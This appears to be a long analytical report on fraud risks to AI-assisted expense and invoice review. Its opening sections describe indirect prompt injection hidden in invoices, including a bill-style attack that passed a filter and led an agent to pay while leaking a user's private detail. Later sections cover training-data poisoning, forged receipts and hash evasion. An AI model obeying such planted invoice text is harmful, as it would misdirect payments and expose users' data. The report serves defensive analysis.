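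A hidden instruction is text that an attacker puts in a document for the model to obey. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model only through something it reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a situation similar to expense claims, in which the applicant writes the document that the model evaluates. Attackers can conceal the text in formatting, unusual characters or white space, where a human reader may miss it.

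A claimant's document can steer a language model because the model receives the document and the firm's instructions as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to give priority to the firm's instructions. But the model learns this priority from examples and may not follow it on text unlike those examples. Conventional payment software separates instructions from data more firmly, since it treats whatever appears in the merchant field as a name.

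Invoices make the problem harder because their normal purpose is to request payment of a certain sum into a certain account. A model that ignored every request in an invoice couldn't process it. The model has to distinguish legitimate requests from attacks, and a careful attacker will make the two look alike.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) examines a defence that turns text into an image before the model reads it. Human testers placed the attacker's request at the end of an ordinary-looking invoice. For one combination of user task and attacker's goal, this worked on all four targeted models when they received text, and on three when they received an image. It also worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, although more elaborate messages written to sound authoritative often failed on that model. These are individual examples, so they don't give an overall success rate or show how newer models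 would respond.

Filters that look for suspicious text have trouble with the same disguise. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter removed almost all of a crude attack, leaving no harmful instructions for the agent, a language model that can take actions. When the attack was written as a bill, the filter let it through unchanged and the agent paid. The bill was for only 0.01, but the payment reference was supposed to include a private detail about the user. The attack was meant to obtain that information, so a limit on the payment amount would not have stopped it.

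Some misleading text contains no instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) studies language models that review contracts, where the other party may want to influence the review. It distinguishes text meant to direct the review from text that only asserts something or claims authority, and treats the second kind as outside the scope of the filters it tested. A false note on an expense claim saying that a manager has already approved it would be text of the second kind, and the firm can check it against its own records. The paper reports few documented attacks on contract review outside research.

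### What the model is allowed to do

The damage from a hidden instruction depends on the model's permissions, but even a model that only recommends a decision can mislead the person who makes it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests instructions that make a model leave out information or replace true information with false, as well as ones that override its task. At the example firm, an omission could be harder to notice than an unexplained recommendation to approve, because an approver who read only the model's summary would have no sign that a warning was missing.

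If the model can approve claims by itself, whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much the model may release and what the attacker loses if she fails. The firm usually puts that loss at 200 euros, which is probably too low for this attack. She could blame a misread amount on the software, but she would find it hard to explain hidden text addressed to a language model. If discovery cost her 5,000 euros, she would need to succeed 93% of the time to break even on 400-euro claims, but only 20% of the time on 20,000-euro claims. The threat of punishment therefore protects the firm much better when the model can approve only small amounts. A model that can also change suppliers' bank details is more dangerous, because the attacker could redirect payments that the firm owes to others.

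In the firm's attack tree, a hidden instruction needs its own branch, with an AND node at the top because three conditions must all hold: the text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and the model's permissions have to cover the action. Adapting a claim to the fraud score doesn't need a new branch, since the claimant still has to produce a false receipt or reuse a real one. Adapting the claim does raise the probability of the existing leaf "Pass the remaining checks", so the firm should estimate that probability for a claimant who chooses the amount and timing with the fraud score in mind.

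## How well do forged documents work?

When the employee at the example firm submits a visible forgery, with 384 euros on the receipt instead of 84, the extraction model correctly reads 384. A more accurate model would only read the false amount more reliably, and adversarial training wouldn't help either, since a person would read the same amount. To stop this route, the firm has to check whether the receipt really came from the restaurant or whether the dinner cost 384 euros.

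### Editing a real document or generating a new one

An edited document keeps most of the original, including the real merchant, layout and paper, so very little of it is false. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI image editors to change one number in each of 4,061 genuine receipts and forms. The changed area covered a median of 0.92% of the image. Each edit took less than a second and cost about $0.01.

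Only two of the seven editors tested were good enough. The others wrote wrong digits, blurred the text or mismatched the font, and rewording the request didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 was among those that failed, but its successor, GPT-Image-2, edited documents well enough for researchers to make more than 3,000 forgeries, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

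Software can also rewrite the text inside a PDF without editing an image. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI agents do this to 47 real documents, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The agents replaced the owners' identities with those of three invented loan applicants, left the fonts, layout and amounts unchanged, and produced 134 forged files.

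A wholly generated document has no original, so the generator has to invent everything and make it consistent. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made 935 receipts this way for *GPT4o-Receipt*. One model wrote the text and another rendered it as a photograph of creased paper. The receipts looked realistic, but subtotals and taxes were often wrong because the image model drew the digits as shapes without adding them up.

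Cheaper forgery adds little to the cheat's profit at the example firm. If a forged receipt cost nothing instead of 10 euros, her expected profit would rise from 90 to 100 euros. If a better forgery raised her chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, her expected profit would rise to 270 euros with the cost still at 10 euros. The number of people who can make a convincing forgery may matter more than the cost or the success rate. Business Age reports that Mason Wilder of the fraud examiners' association ACFE told the Financial Times in October 2025 that "there is zero barrier for entry", whereas five years earlier people might have needed to know Photoshop.

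### How common are generated receipts?

The most detailed counts come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. It found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it caught in March 2025. By September they made up 14% of fraudulent documents, according to TechRadar's *Workers are scamming their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts*, and by mid-May 2026 the share was 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. These are shares of detected fakes, and AppZen's technology chief says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

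The 2026 figure is based on 1,471 generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143. That is about eight receipts and $850 per affected company. AppZen can't count the fakes it missed, and some of the increase could come from better detection.

The generated receipts averaged about $100, against $182 for older fakes made from templates. AppZen thinks cheats keep the amounts low to stay under automatic approval limits. At the example firm, where a failed claim costs the cheat 200 euros, a 100-euro claim breaks even only if two out of three succeed. Anyone who makes such claims must expect to get away with most of them or to suffer little if caught. But the amounts may also be low because ordinary meals and taxi rides are cheap.

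Surveys by software vendors suggest much wider use. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of surveyed business professionals in the US and UK admitted making a fake receipt with AI. Only 19% said they had used one to get back more than they had spent. Some of the others may have replaced a lost receipt for a real expense, which is forgery but doesn't produce an unjustified payment. In a SAP Concur survey described in Accounting Today, one in ten respondents said they knew that people in their organisation were falsifying receipts with AI.

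The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and the software company SAS surveyed ACFE members in October 2025 for the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026). Of the respondents, 55% expected AI document forgery to increase significantly over the next two years, and 7% thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud. 23% said their organisation used data analytics to look for travel and entertainment expense fraud. The survey was sent to 77,392 members and received 713 usable responses, so those who answered may be unusually interested in the subject.

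### Can people recognise a forgery?

Ren and colleagues gave their forged files to three people who had worked as loan underwriters or processors. Each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing that anyone had altered them. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) included a reason that pointed to an actual edit. In all 14, the reviewer had noticed numbers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers on one statement. Reviewers also complained that some transactions looked cropped and some backgrounds inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same features.

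They found mismatches more easily within a file than between files:

| Mismatched numbers | Files reviewed | Judgements that pointed to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The editing software had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. A more consistent forgery would have given the reviewers none of the clues they used. The result is a rough guide, since there were only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 for the whole package. Every file was a forgery, so the study didn't measure how often they would have suspected a genuine one. The edits also left the amounts alone, whereas changing an amount may create a total that doesn't add up.

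False suspicion of real documents can be a serious problem. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that people judged 51.3% of real receipts and lists to be synthetic. Their reasons included creases, blur and poor alignment, which all occur in ordinary photographs of receipts. They also accepted as real 43.1% of synthetic pictures of damaged electronics and appliances, the kind of picture a claimant might send to an insurer.

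In November 2025, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quoted the more optimistic view that generated receipts are still fairly easy to spot for someone who knows what to look for, partly because the added wear is too uniform. That may be true of careless fakes, but people in the GPT-Image-2 test identified the forgeries only 50.1% of the time. A reviewer who treats odd-looking creases as evidence could also accuse honest colleagues.

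### Can software recognise a forgery?

Forensic models check an image for traces left by editing or generation. Researchers often measure these models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Wu and colleagues tested two such models on 812 of their forgeries and the 812 originals. TruFor, a general forgery detector, had an AUC of 0.751, and DocTamper, trained on edited documents, had 0.563. Their developers had reported 0.96 and 0.98 on other forgeries. DocTamper had learned to detect the traces of conventional editing, such as copying and pasting, but AI editors leave different traces. TruFor scored 0.778 on forgeries from one AI editor and 0.521 on those from the other, although only 85 images came from the second editor.

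Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues (2025), in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, had even less success. They used a generative model to edit 4,977 invoices and 347 receipts, then applied a detector designed for AI-edited images. Its average AUC was 0.52 and its average accuracy 51%, little better than guessing, although they describe its performance as promising.

Training detectors on documents helps them recognise AI-made ones. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on 17 sets of document images, each half genuine and half AI-made. The best, PROBE, was right 70.2% of the time on average. The researchers' own detector, trained on photographed documents, reached 85.3%, even though its training images came from an older model and not from the generators in the test. Part of the improvement came from examining the area with the most text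 instead of the centre of the page, because blank paper shows few traces of generation.

The averages hide large differences between generators. The table shows accuracy on five of the sets.

| AI-made half of the set | PROBE | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| Generated with GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Photographed, edited with FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
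| Photographed, edited with Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Digital originals, edited with Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |

An accuracy of 36.1% means that PROBE flagged genuine digital documents more often than edited ones. Suppliers often send invoices as digital files, so a firm that tested a detector only on photographed receipts could badly overestimate how well it works on invoices.

Ordinary image processing can also remove the traces. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy after light JPEG compression. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors and three general vision-language models on 20,000 text-heavy images. None was more than 80% accurate, and routine changes to the images pushed the detectors' accuracy towards chance. The example firm should therefore run any detector on the original upload, before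 its own image processing removes evidence.

Some failures come from the cut-off rather than the detector. To limit false alarms to 5%, Fu and colleagues had to set one detector's cut-off at 0.779 for areas without text but at 0.214 for areas with dense text. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector would miss many forgeries in dense text that it had scored as unusual. A firm can correct for this by using its own genuine receipts to choose the cut-off.

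### General-purpose models and arithmetic

Tests of general-purpose models gave very different results. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.509 in the test by Wu and colleagues. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 0.975, well above that of the 30 people who looked at the same collection. The people noticed visual flaws better than any of the five models tested, but couldn't see at a glance that a subtotal was wrong.

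The studies asked their models different questions, which probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether anyone had digitally altered a number, while Zhang, Ren and colleagues told their models to check the sums, the tax and the address. Many of the edits by Wu and colleagues also changed telephone numbers or addresses, which checking the sums cannot reveal.

The F1 score of 0.975 is less impressive than it looks. About three quarters of the receipts were generated, so calling every receipt fake would score 0.86. The generated images were also PNG files and the real ones JPEGs, which could have made them easier to tell apart. Results varied widely across the five models. Grok 4 caught nearly every generated receipt but also flagged 90.3% of the real ones, while Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash balanced the two kinds of error better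 and flagged only 2.3% of real receipts.

Once a firm has extracted the items from a receipt, it can check that they add up to the total without using a language model. This check takes little compute and is worth having, but it will catch fewer forgeries as image generators get better at numbers. It also can't catch a receipt whose false items add up to the false total.

Simiao Ren, who co-wrote *AIForge-Doc*, *GPT4o-Receipt* and the study of loan reviewers, works at Scam AI, a company that sells fraud detectors. The company benefits if people and existing detectors do badly. However, Fu and colleagues, who work mainly at Baidu and Chinese universities, also found large weaknesses.

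### What a detector would do at the example firm

In the tests by Fu and colleagues, one of the better existing detectors caught 59.4% of generated documents when false alarms were limited to 5%. It caught 72.7% of photographs of other things generated in the same way. If the firm used it on 10,000 receipts and ten were forged (an invented figure), it would catch about six forgeries and flag about 500 genuine receipts. Reviewers would then have to find the six fakes among more than 500 suspicious-looking claims, and people did poorly at this task in the tests above.

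Even so, this detector could make forgery unprofitable. If every flag stops a claim and is independent of the firm's other checks, the chance that a forged receipt succeeds falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, and the cheat loses an average of 88 euros per claim instead of gaining 90. But the detector caught between 23% and 95% of forgeries, depending on the generator and its settings. At 23%, forgery still makes an average profit of 21 euros per claim.

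### Is this a new problem for accountants?

Thornton and colleagues report that some accountants see nothing new in AI-generated invoices. People have always forged documents, and firms already compare invoices with purchase orders, verify suppliers and reconcile payments with bank records. An invoice for goods that nobody ordered should fail these checks however genuine it looks.

Thornton and colleagues reply that generative AI makes forgeries more convincing and easier to produce in bulk. A forger can imitate a supplier's invoice numbers and usual items, and add emails that seem to come from the supplier. Small firms have fewer controls and less time to examine each transaction. The paper, funded by the accounting-software company Sage, supports these claims mainly by argument and doesn't measure how often such invoices get past existing controls.

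Both sides are partly right, because different kinds of payment have different controls. A large company that matches every invoice with an order and a delivery has little reason to care how realistic a forged invoice looks. An expense receipt, however, may be the only evidence of a purchase. If the employee at the example firm paid for dinner with a company card, the firm can compare her receipt for 384 euros with the 84 euros on the card statement, but if she paid in cash, it has only the receipt.

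### Forging the accounting records

Comparing a document with other records works only if those records are true. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) examines how an insider could forge those records. Companies record each transaction as a journal entry with an amount, an account and other details, and auditors run software over these entries to find unusual ones. The researchers wanted to generate false entries that neither the software nor an auditor reading them would find suspicious.

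Researchers trained an adversarial autoencoder, a type of neural network, on real accounting entries, including 307,457 lines from one company's financial year. One part of the network reduces each entry to two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a map, and another part turns points back into entries. Training also forces the points into separate clusters, which turned out to match ordinary processes such as supplier invoices or automated payments. Someone can pick a point inside a cluster and have the network turn it into a new entry that resembles the company's normal business.

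Schreyer and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an invoice for $47,632.45 exceeds a $25,000 approval limit, so the insider replaces it with five generated entries, each below the limit, that add up to the same total. In the second, a payment of $8,920 stands out because it involves an account the company rarely uses. The insider adds 15 similar entries so that the account no longer looks unusual.

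In these examples, the method produced plausible entries, but the researchers did not measure how many would get past an audit. The insider also needs permission to change the accounting system, so the method would belong under system access in the firm's tree, as a way to hide a changed payment record. Evidence outside the system could still reveal the fraud, since the bank's records may show a single payment of $47,632.45. The 15 extra entries would also raise the balance of the rarely used account unless the insider offset them elsewhere.

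### What signatures and confirmation can prove

A digital signature lets a firm check that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the restaurant signed its receipts, changing 84 to 384 would make the signature invalid. Thornton and colleagues recommend signatures and JPEG Trust, a standard for attaching information about an image's origin and history. They also recommend electronic invoicing, in which a supplier sends structured data through a network that verifies the sender, so the firm doesn't have to rely on a picture or a PDF.

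None of these methods shows that the original content was true. A supplier can sign an invoice for goods it never delivered. A camera's record of origin can show that an employee took a photograph, but the document in the photograph may still be forged. An intruder with a stolen login can send an authenticated invoice, much as the group that defrauded the Chinese tax platform did.

A missing signature proves little either, as long as many honest businesses don't use signatures. Thornton and colleagues note that small firms and companies trading across borders still rely on manual invoices. The example firm could refuse unsigned invoices from a large supplier that normally signs them, but applying the same rule to expenses would mean rejecting most restaurant receipts.

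The firm can also check the document with its issuer. Ren and colleagues suggest obtaining records that the issuer has confirmed, or getting account data through a trusted channel, because matching names and numbers can't prove that a document is authentic. A restaurant that looks up the receipt would find 84 euros and expose the edit, even if the image were perfect. But the firm needs to find the restaurant's contact details independently, because more than 900 of the edits in *AIForge-Doc* changed a telephone number, and a firm that called a forged number might reach the forger.

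Confirmation from an honest issuer proves that the purchase took place, but not that it was for business or that the firm hasn't already paid for it. A genuine receipt submitted a second time would pass this check. So would a false invoice from a supplier who is part of the fraud, because the supplier would confirm it.

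## How do duplicate claims and system access get round the model?

An employee at the example firm has a genuine restaurant receipt for 400 euros. The firm repays her in March, and in May she submits the receipt again. The extraction model reads it correctly, and it passes every forgery check. The claim is false only because the firm has already paid it, so the firm can detect the fraud only by comparing the claim with earlier payments. Someone with access to the payment system may not need a receipt.

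Many duplicates are honest mistakes. Verschuuren, Palazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised machine learning techniques for data matching based on similarity metrics*, attribute duplicate invoice records to human error, faulty digitisation and poorly connected systems. An employee caught with a duplicate can therefore say she forgot submitting the first one. In the firm's first calculation, a cheat lost an average of 25 euros on a duplicate. If the excuse cuts the cost of failure from 200 to 50 euros, as it might the first time she is caught, she makes an average profit of 80 euros, nearly as much as from a forged receipt.

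### Comparing files and pictures

The simplest check finds identical files by comparing their cryptographic hashes. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do, so false alarms are rare. But changing even one pixel changes the hash substantially, so the check misses a second photograph of the same receipt, or even the first photograph saved again at a different quality.

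A perceptual hash changes only gradually as the picture changes. One common type keeps the coarse pattern of light and dark and discards fine detail. If *h* is the hash, *r* an earlier receipt and *q* the new one, the software treats them as the same picture when

*d*(*h*(*r*), *h*(*q*)) ≤ *T*

where *d* is the number of bits in which the two hashes differ and *T* is a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

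*MONET* (2026), a large image collection, used such a hash to remove about 21.6 million images. The hash was robust to mild compression, resizing and small overlays, but sensitive to crops, flips and colour shifts. Photographing a receipt again under a different lamp changes both the cropping and the colour, so the check could miss a copy even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

Receipts may also cause many false alarms. In *MONET*, some unrelated images had hashes that differed by only one bit, including pictures of a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background. Two receipts from the same restaurant are far more alike, since they share a logo and layout and may differ only in a few small characters.

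*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical images, checked 5,000 pairs by hand. Most pairs that the hash flagged were real duplicates, but it probably missed many others. The hash value also depended on how the software converted, rotated and resized each image. If the example firm changes how it cleans up images, it should recompute the hashes of old receipts, or it may no longer recognise copies of them.

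### Why a slightly altered copy can escape

Small changes to a picture can move a gradual hash just beyond the threshold while a person still sees the same picture. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, did this to more than 99.9% of images in tests on five common perceptual hashes. Raising the threshold enough to make the attack harder would have produced too many false alarms to manage.

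Their attacker didn't know how the hash worked but could compute it for any image as often as necessary. A claimant at the example firm, however, never sees a hash. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer neural-network hashes in *Double Down on Defense*. Attackers who knew everything about the hash and its threshold evaded it in 98.6% of attempts on average, while those without access to its internals succeeded in 20.6%.

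Suppose these averages held for receipts, and an altered copy that escaped the image check had a 0.8 chance of passing the remaining checks. With the usual 400-euro gain, 5-euro cost and 200-euro loss on failure, the results would be:

| What the cheat knows | Chance of success | Expected profit per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hash | 0.16 | −106 euros |
| The hash and its threshold | 0.79 | 268 euros |

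Sun and colleagues also developed a defence that lowers the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. Part of it replaces the single comparison with many. The software adds random noise to both images, compares them, repeats this many times and goes with the majority. This gives a mathematical guarantee that no alteration smaller than a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. The size is

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

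where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, for example, *R* is about 0.32.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes, within a radius of about 0.3 in their tests. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing 100 pixels by 0.03 each would reach that limit, and rewriting a single digit would far exceed it. The defence still stopped most of the larger attacks that Sun and colleagues tried, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks of that size.

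The other part of the defence would be hard to use for expenses. It makes small changes to the original image before publication, so that later copies are easier to recognise. This works for a platform that publishes pictures, but the example firm doesn't see a receipt until the employee submits it, and she still has the paper original. The firm could use the repeated comparisons alone, but it shouldn't expect the full reduction.

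### Matching on content

The receipt still shows the same merchant, date and amount however the cheat alters the pixels. If the firm compares these fields, fooling the image check gains her little. Suppose this content check catches nine out of ten copies, independently of the image check. Even a cheat who knows the hash then succeeds only about 8% of the time and loses an average of 158 euros per claim.

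To beat the content check, she has to either change a field that a person would also read, which makes the receipt a visible forgery, or make the extraction model misread the field. The experiments on cheques and invoices showed that causing a misreading is much harder than shifting a hash. If the firm uses both checks, the leaf "Change only what the machine reads" in its attack tree becomes an AND node, because one alteration has to defeat both the image match and the text extraction. A more accurate extraction model helps here, unlike with forged receipts.

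Content matching has to allow for small differences, since an honest clerk may type the same invoice number in two ways. Comparing every pair of invoices is impractical. Verschuuren and colleagues mention companies with up to a million invoices, or about 500 billion pairs, so they compared only invoices that shared at least one field. They scored how similar each pair's fields were, for instance by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one invoice number into another, and used a model to estimate the probability of a duplicate from those scores.

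Even after this grouping, there were about 100 ordinary pairs for every duplicate. If a model caught 90% of duplicates and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other pairs, it would raise about two false alarms for every real duplicate. Verschuuren and colleagues report that false alarms remained a problem with their models, and they recommend a score that lets each company decide how much worse a missed duplicate is than a false alarm. Their best model outperformed a commercial product from FISCAL Technologies, where three of them worked. The labels came from customers, though, so any fraud they had missed would probably have counted as an ordinary pair.

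Requiring an exact match may not prevent false alarms either. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) simulated a merger of companies' customer databases and compared three ways of finding duplicate company records:

| Method | Flagged pairs that were real duplicates | Real duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| Similarity score | 99.9% | 76.9% |
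| Both together | 90.6% | 93.1% |

Almost all the false matches from the combined method came from the exact rule. Something similar could happen with expenses. If five colleagues each buy the same 14-euro lunch, their receipts have the same merchant, date and amount, but none is a duplicate. Adding the receipt number and print time to the comparison would separate most of these cases, if the model can read those fields.

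Two text-recognition programs can also produce different text from the same page. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) ran two programs on 400,000 scanned pages. Amazon's Textract produced 84.6 million words and Tesseract 69.3 million, and on thousands of pages only one of them found any text. A firm that switches programs could therefore store two different texts for the same receipt. The audit doesn't show how often the programs disagree on a clearly printed total, which matters more for finding duplicates than the word count.

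### When two payers share no data

None of these checks works if the earlier payment is in someone else's records. A supplier can send one invoice to two subsidiaries with separate accounting systems, and a traveller can claim for the same lost suitcase from two insurers. Each payer sees a genuine document for the first time. A company can catch duplicates across its subsidiaries by searching all their accounting systems together. Separate companies need a shared register that shows whether another has already paid.

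A shared register raises a privacy problem, because insurers can't freely share their customers' claims. They could share hashes of the main fields instead, but a cryptographic hash of "84.00" is entirely different from one of "84". All members would have to write the fields identically, and a single misread character would stop a duplicate's hash from matching. Hashes of such simple data are also easy to reverse by trying every plausible merchant, date and amount, unless the members add a secret key. A register that compares the fields themselves can tolerate small differences, but it has to hold more private information.

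A match in the register doesn't prove fraud, because a patient with two health policies may legitimately claim part of a bill from each. The register therefore needs to record how much each insurer paid as well as which bill it was for. It also can't reveal duplicate claims made to payers who haven't joined.

Cheques present the same problem in a simpler form. Someone who deposits a cheque by phone photographs it and keeps the paper, so she can deposit it again through another bank's app or at a branch. The second bank has no record of the first deposit, and its software correctly reads a genuine cheque. A note on the back such as "for mobile deposit only" helps if the customer wrote it before the first deposit and the second bank looks for it.

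The bank that holds the payer's account can detect the duplicate more easily, because both deposits eventually reach it. Every cheque carries an account number and a serial number, so that bank can look for a repeated pair of numbers without comparing images. It can refuse the second payment, but by then the second bank may have let the customer withdraw the money. Banks can reduce this risk by sharing deposit records faster or by making customers wait for the money, though waiting also inconveniences honest customers.

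### Diverting a genuine payment

In payment diversion, the thief changes where the money goes without altering the claim. He takes over or imitates a supplier's email account and asks the accounts department to update the supplier's bank details. After a clerk changes the record, the supplier sends a genuine invoice for goods it has delivered. The model reads the invoice correctly, the software matches it with the order, and the payment goes to the thief. The company may not discover the fraud until the supplier sends a reminder weeks later.

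The extraction model could help to stop this. A genuine invoice often shows the supplier's real account number, so the software can compare it with the changed record. To get past that check, the thief would also have to intercept the invoice and edit the number, which combines system access with a visible forgery.

The FBI counts most such frauds as business email compromise, in which criminals take over email accounts or other channels, by deception or by breaking in, to get unauthorised transfers from businesses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about it, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. It made up 2.5% of all complaints but 15% of losses, the second-largest share after investment fraud. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

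These figures include only what victims reported. They also combine cases where thieves broke into an account with cases where thieves sent a convincing email from outside, so they don't show how often system access was necessary. The FBI lists account takeover separately as a fraud trend, with about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses.

An intruder can also change the rules for a whole class of payments. If someone raised the example firm's automatic approval limit to 4,000 euros and a forged receipt for that amount still had a 0.5 chance of approval, the expected profit from the forgery would rise from 90 to 1,890 euros. That one change would apply to every later claim, and each claim would appear to comply with the rules. The firm could find the change in its logs unless the person who made it could edit them.

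### Insiders who release payments

An insider may already have the access that an outsider needs to steal. ACFE's figures show how much more she can take by tampering with payments than by padding expenses:

| Scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Cheque and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months | $8,800 |
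| Expense reimbursement | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months | $1,900 |

The median loss over all cases was $104,000, and the total exceeded $3.4 billion. These are losses to insiders that investigators uncovered, so they can't simply be added to the FBI's figures, which mostly describe complaints about outsiders.

The type of fraud varies with the perpetrator's job. Cheque and payment tampering occurred in 27% of the cases involving accounting staff, but in only 4% of those involving operations staff. Frauds by senior people also went undetected for longer, with a median duration of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives.

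Many perpetrators didn't have to defeat a working check. When ACFE asked investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud, 33% named a lack of controls and 19% an override of existing ones. To hide the fraud, 19% of perpetrators created false transactions in the accounting system and 14% altered existing ones. More of them, 39%, created false paper documents. Some used several methods, so the shares overlap.

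A case from Michigan shows how an insider and outsiders can divide the work. A contract worker at the state's unemployment agency checked whether claims were legitimate. Between April and June 2020, outsiders filed false claims, many of them with stolen identities, and told her about them by phone and text message. According to the IRS's *State contractor sentenced in $3 million unemployment fraud scheme*, she took bribes and released payment on more than 700 claims, worth about $3.8 million, or roughly $5,400 per claim.

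Insurance Journal (2021) reports that she was sentenced to 58 months in prison and had to repay $3,793,186. She owed nearly the full amount, although she had been paid in bribes.

In a response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explains that its software could stop a payment after receiving conflicting information, at least for programmes outside the CARES Act, the US pandemic relief law. But a dishonest person with permission to lift the stop could still let the payment through. The case is good evidence that a corrupt reviewer can defeat a review process, though it doesn't show that anyone overruled a machine-learning model.

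These frauds add two routes to the system-access branch of the firm's tree:

- System access (OR)
  - Change a payment record (AND)
    - Obtain an approver's login
    - Change the record without anyone noticing
  - Divert a supplier's payment (AND)
    - Get the supplier's bank details changed
    - Receive the money before anyone notices
  - Release a false claim from inside (AND)
    - Submit the claim
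    - Have a dishonest approver release it

An approver who submits her own claim can do both steps of the last route herself. If the firm bars people from approving their own cases, she needs an accomplice, which adds the cost of a bribe and the risk that the other person reports her.

### When access helps an attack on the model

In all three routes, access makes the model irrelevant, but it can also give an attacker what they need to attack the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes ordinary security flaws as possible entry points for attacks on AI, and recommends listing everything about the AI that each flaw would expose, such as its parameters, confidence scores or test results. Test results are useful to an attacker because they show where the model already makes mistakes.

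Their method also distinguishes between intruders who can read all of the model's parameters, read some of them, infer something from the model's behaviour, or observe only how often the firm uses it. A read-only account that shows fraud scores gives its user feedback on every claim, which an ordinary claimant never sees. A firm might consider such an account harmless because it can't move money.

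Whether an attack works can depend on such information. Cartella and colleagues' attacks on a loan model failed until they used the model's real cut-off. Balkanski and colleagues had licensed the cheque software, so they got its confidence scores legally, but an intruder might steal them. However, Carminati and colleagues' simulated thief gained little from knowing how the bank's detector worked.

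At the example firm, knowing the image hash and its threshold raised the expected profit of an altered duplicate from −106 to 268 euros. If the information cost 1,000 euros to steal, the cheat would recover that after four claims on average, as long as the firm had no content check. With an approver's login for the same price, the cheat could release up to 20,000 euros at once, so stealing information makes more sense for someone who can read the settings but can't approve payments.

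An intruder who can change data may be able to alter the model itself. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who adds manipulated pictures to the training data for a road-sign model. The model then classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100, but still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so normal tests don't reveal the problem. The example firm would face a similar risk if it retrained its model on reviewers' corrections, because a dishonest reviewer could enter false ones.

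Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security conclude that no single defence is enough and that firms have to combine protection for the model with ordinary IT security. In the firm's tree, a leaf such as "read the model's settings" therefore goes under both the adversarial input and the altered duplicate. The two branches share this leaf because the cheat needs to steal the settings only once.

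### What newly discovered software flaws change

Researchers and software makers reported far more security flaws in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI now helps to find them. For the example firm, exploiting a flaw in its accounting software is an alternative to stealing an approver's login, so the two belong under an OR node. If exploiting a flaw gives the same access but costs 300 euros instead of 1,000, with the same 0.2 chance of working, the expected profit from changing a payment record rises from 820 to 1,520 euros.

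The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of this risk. A flaw matters to the firm only if it affects software the firm uses, gives the attacker useful access and is still open when the attacker tries it. Discovery also helps defenders, since a supplier can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. A firm that installs fixes quickly may even become safer as researchers find more flaws. The danger is greatest between the announcement of a flaw and the firm's installation of the fix, so the attacker's chance of success at this leaf changes from week to week.

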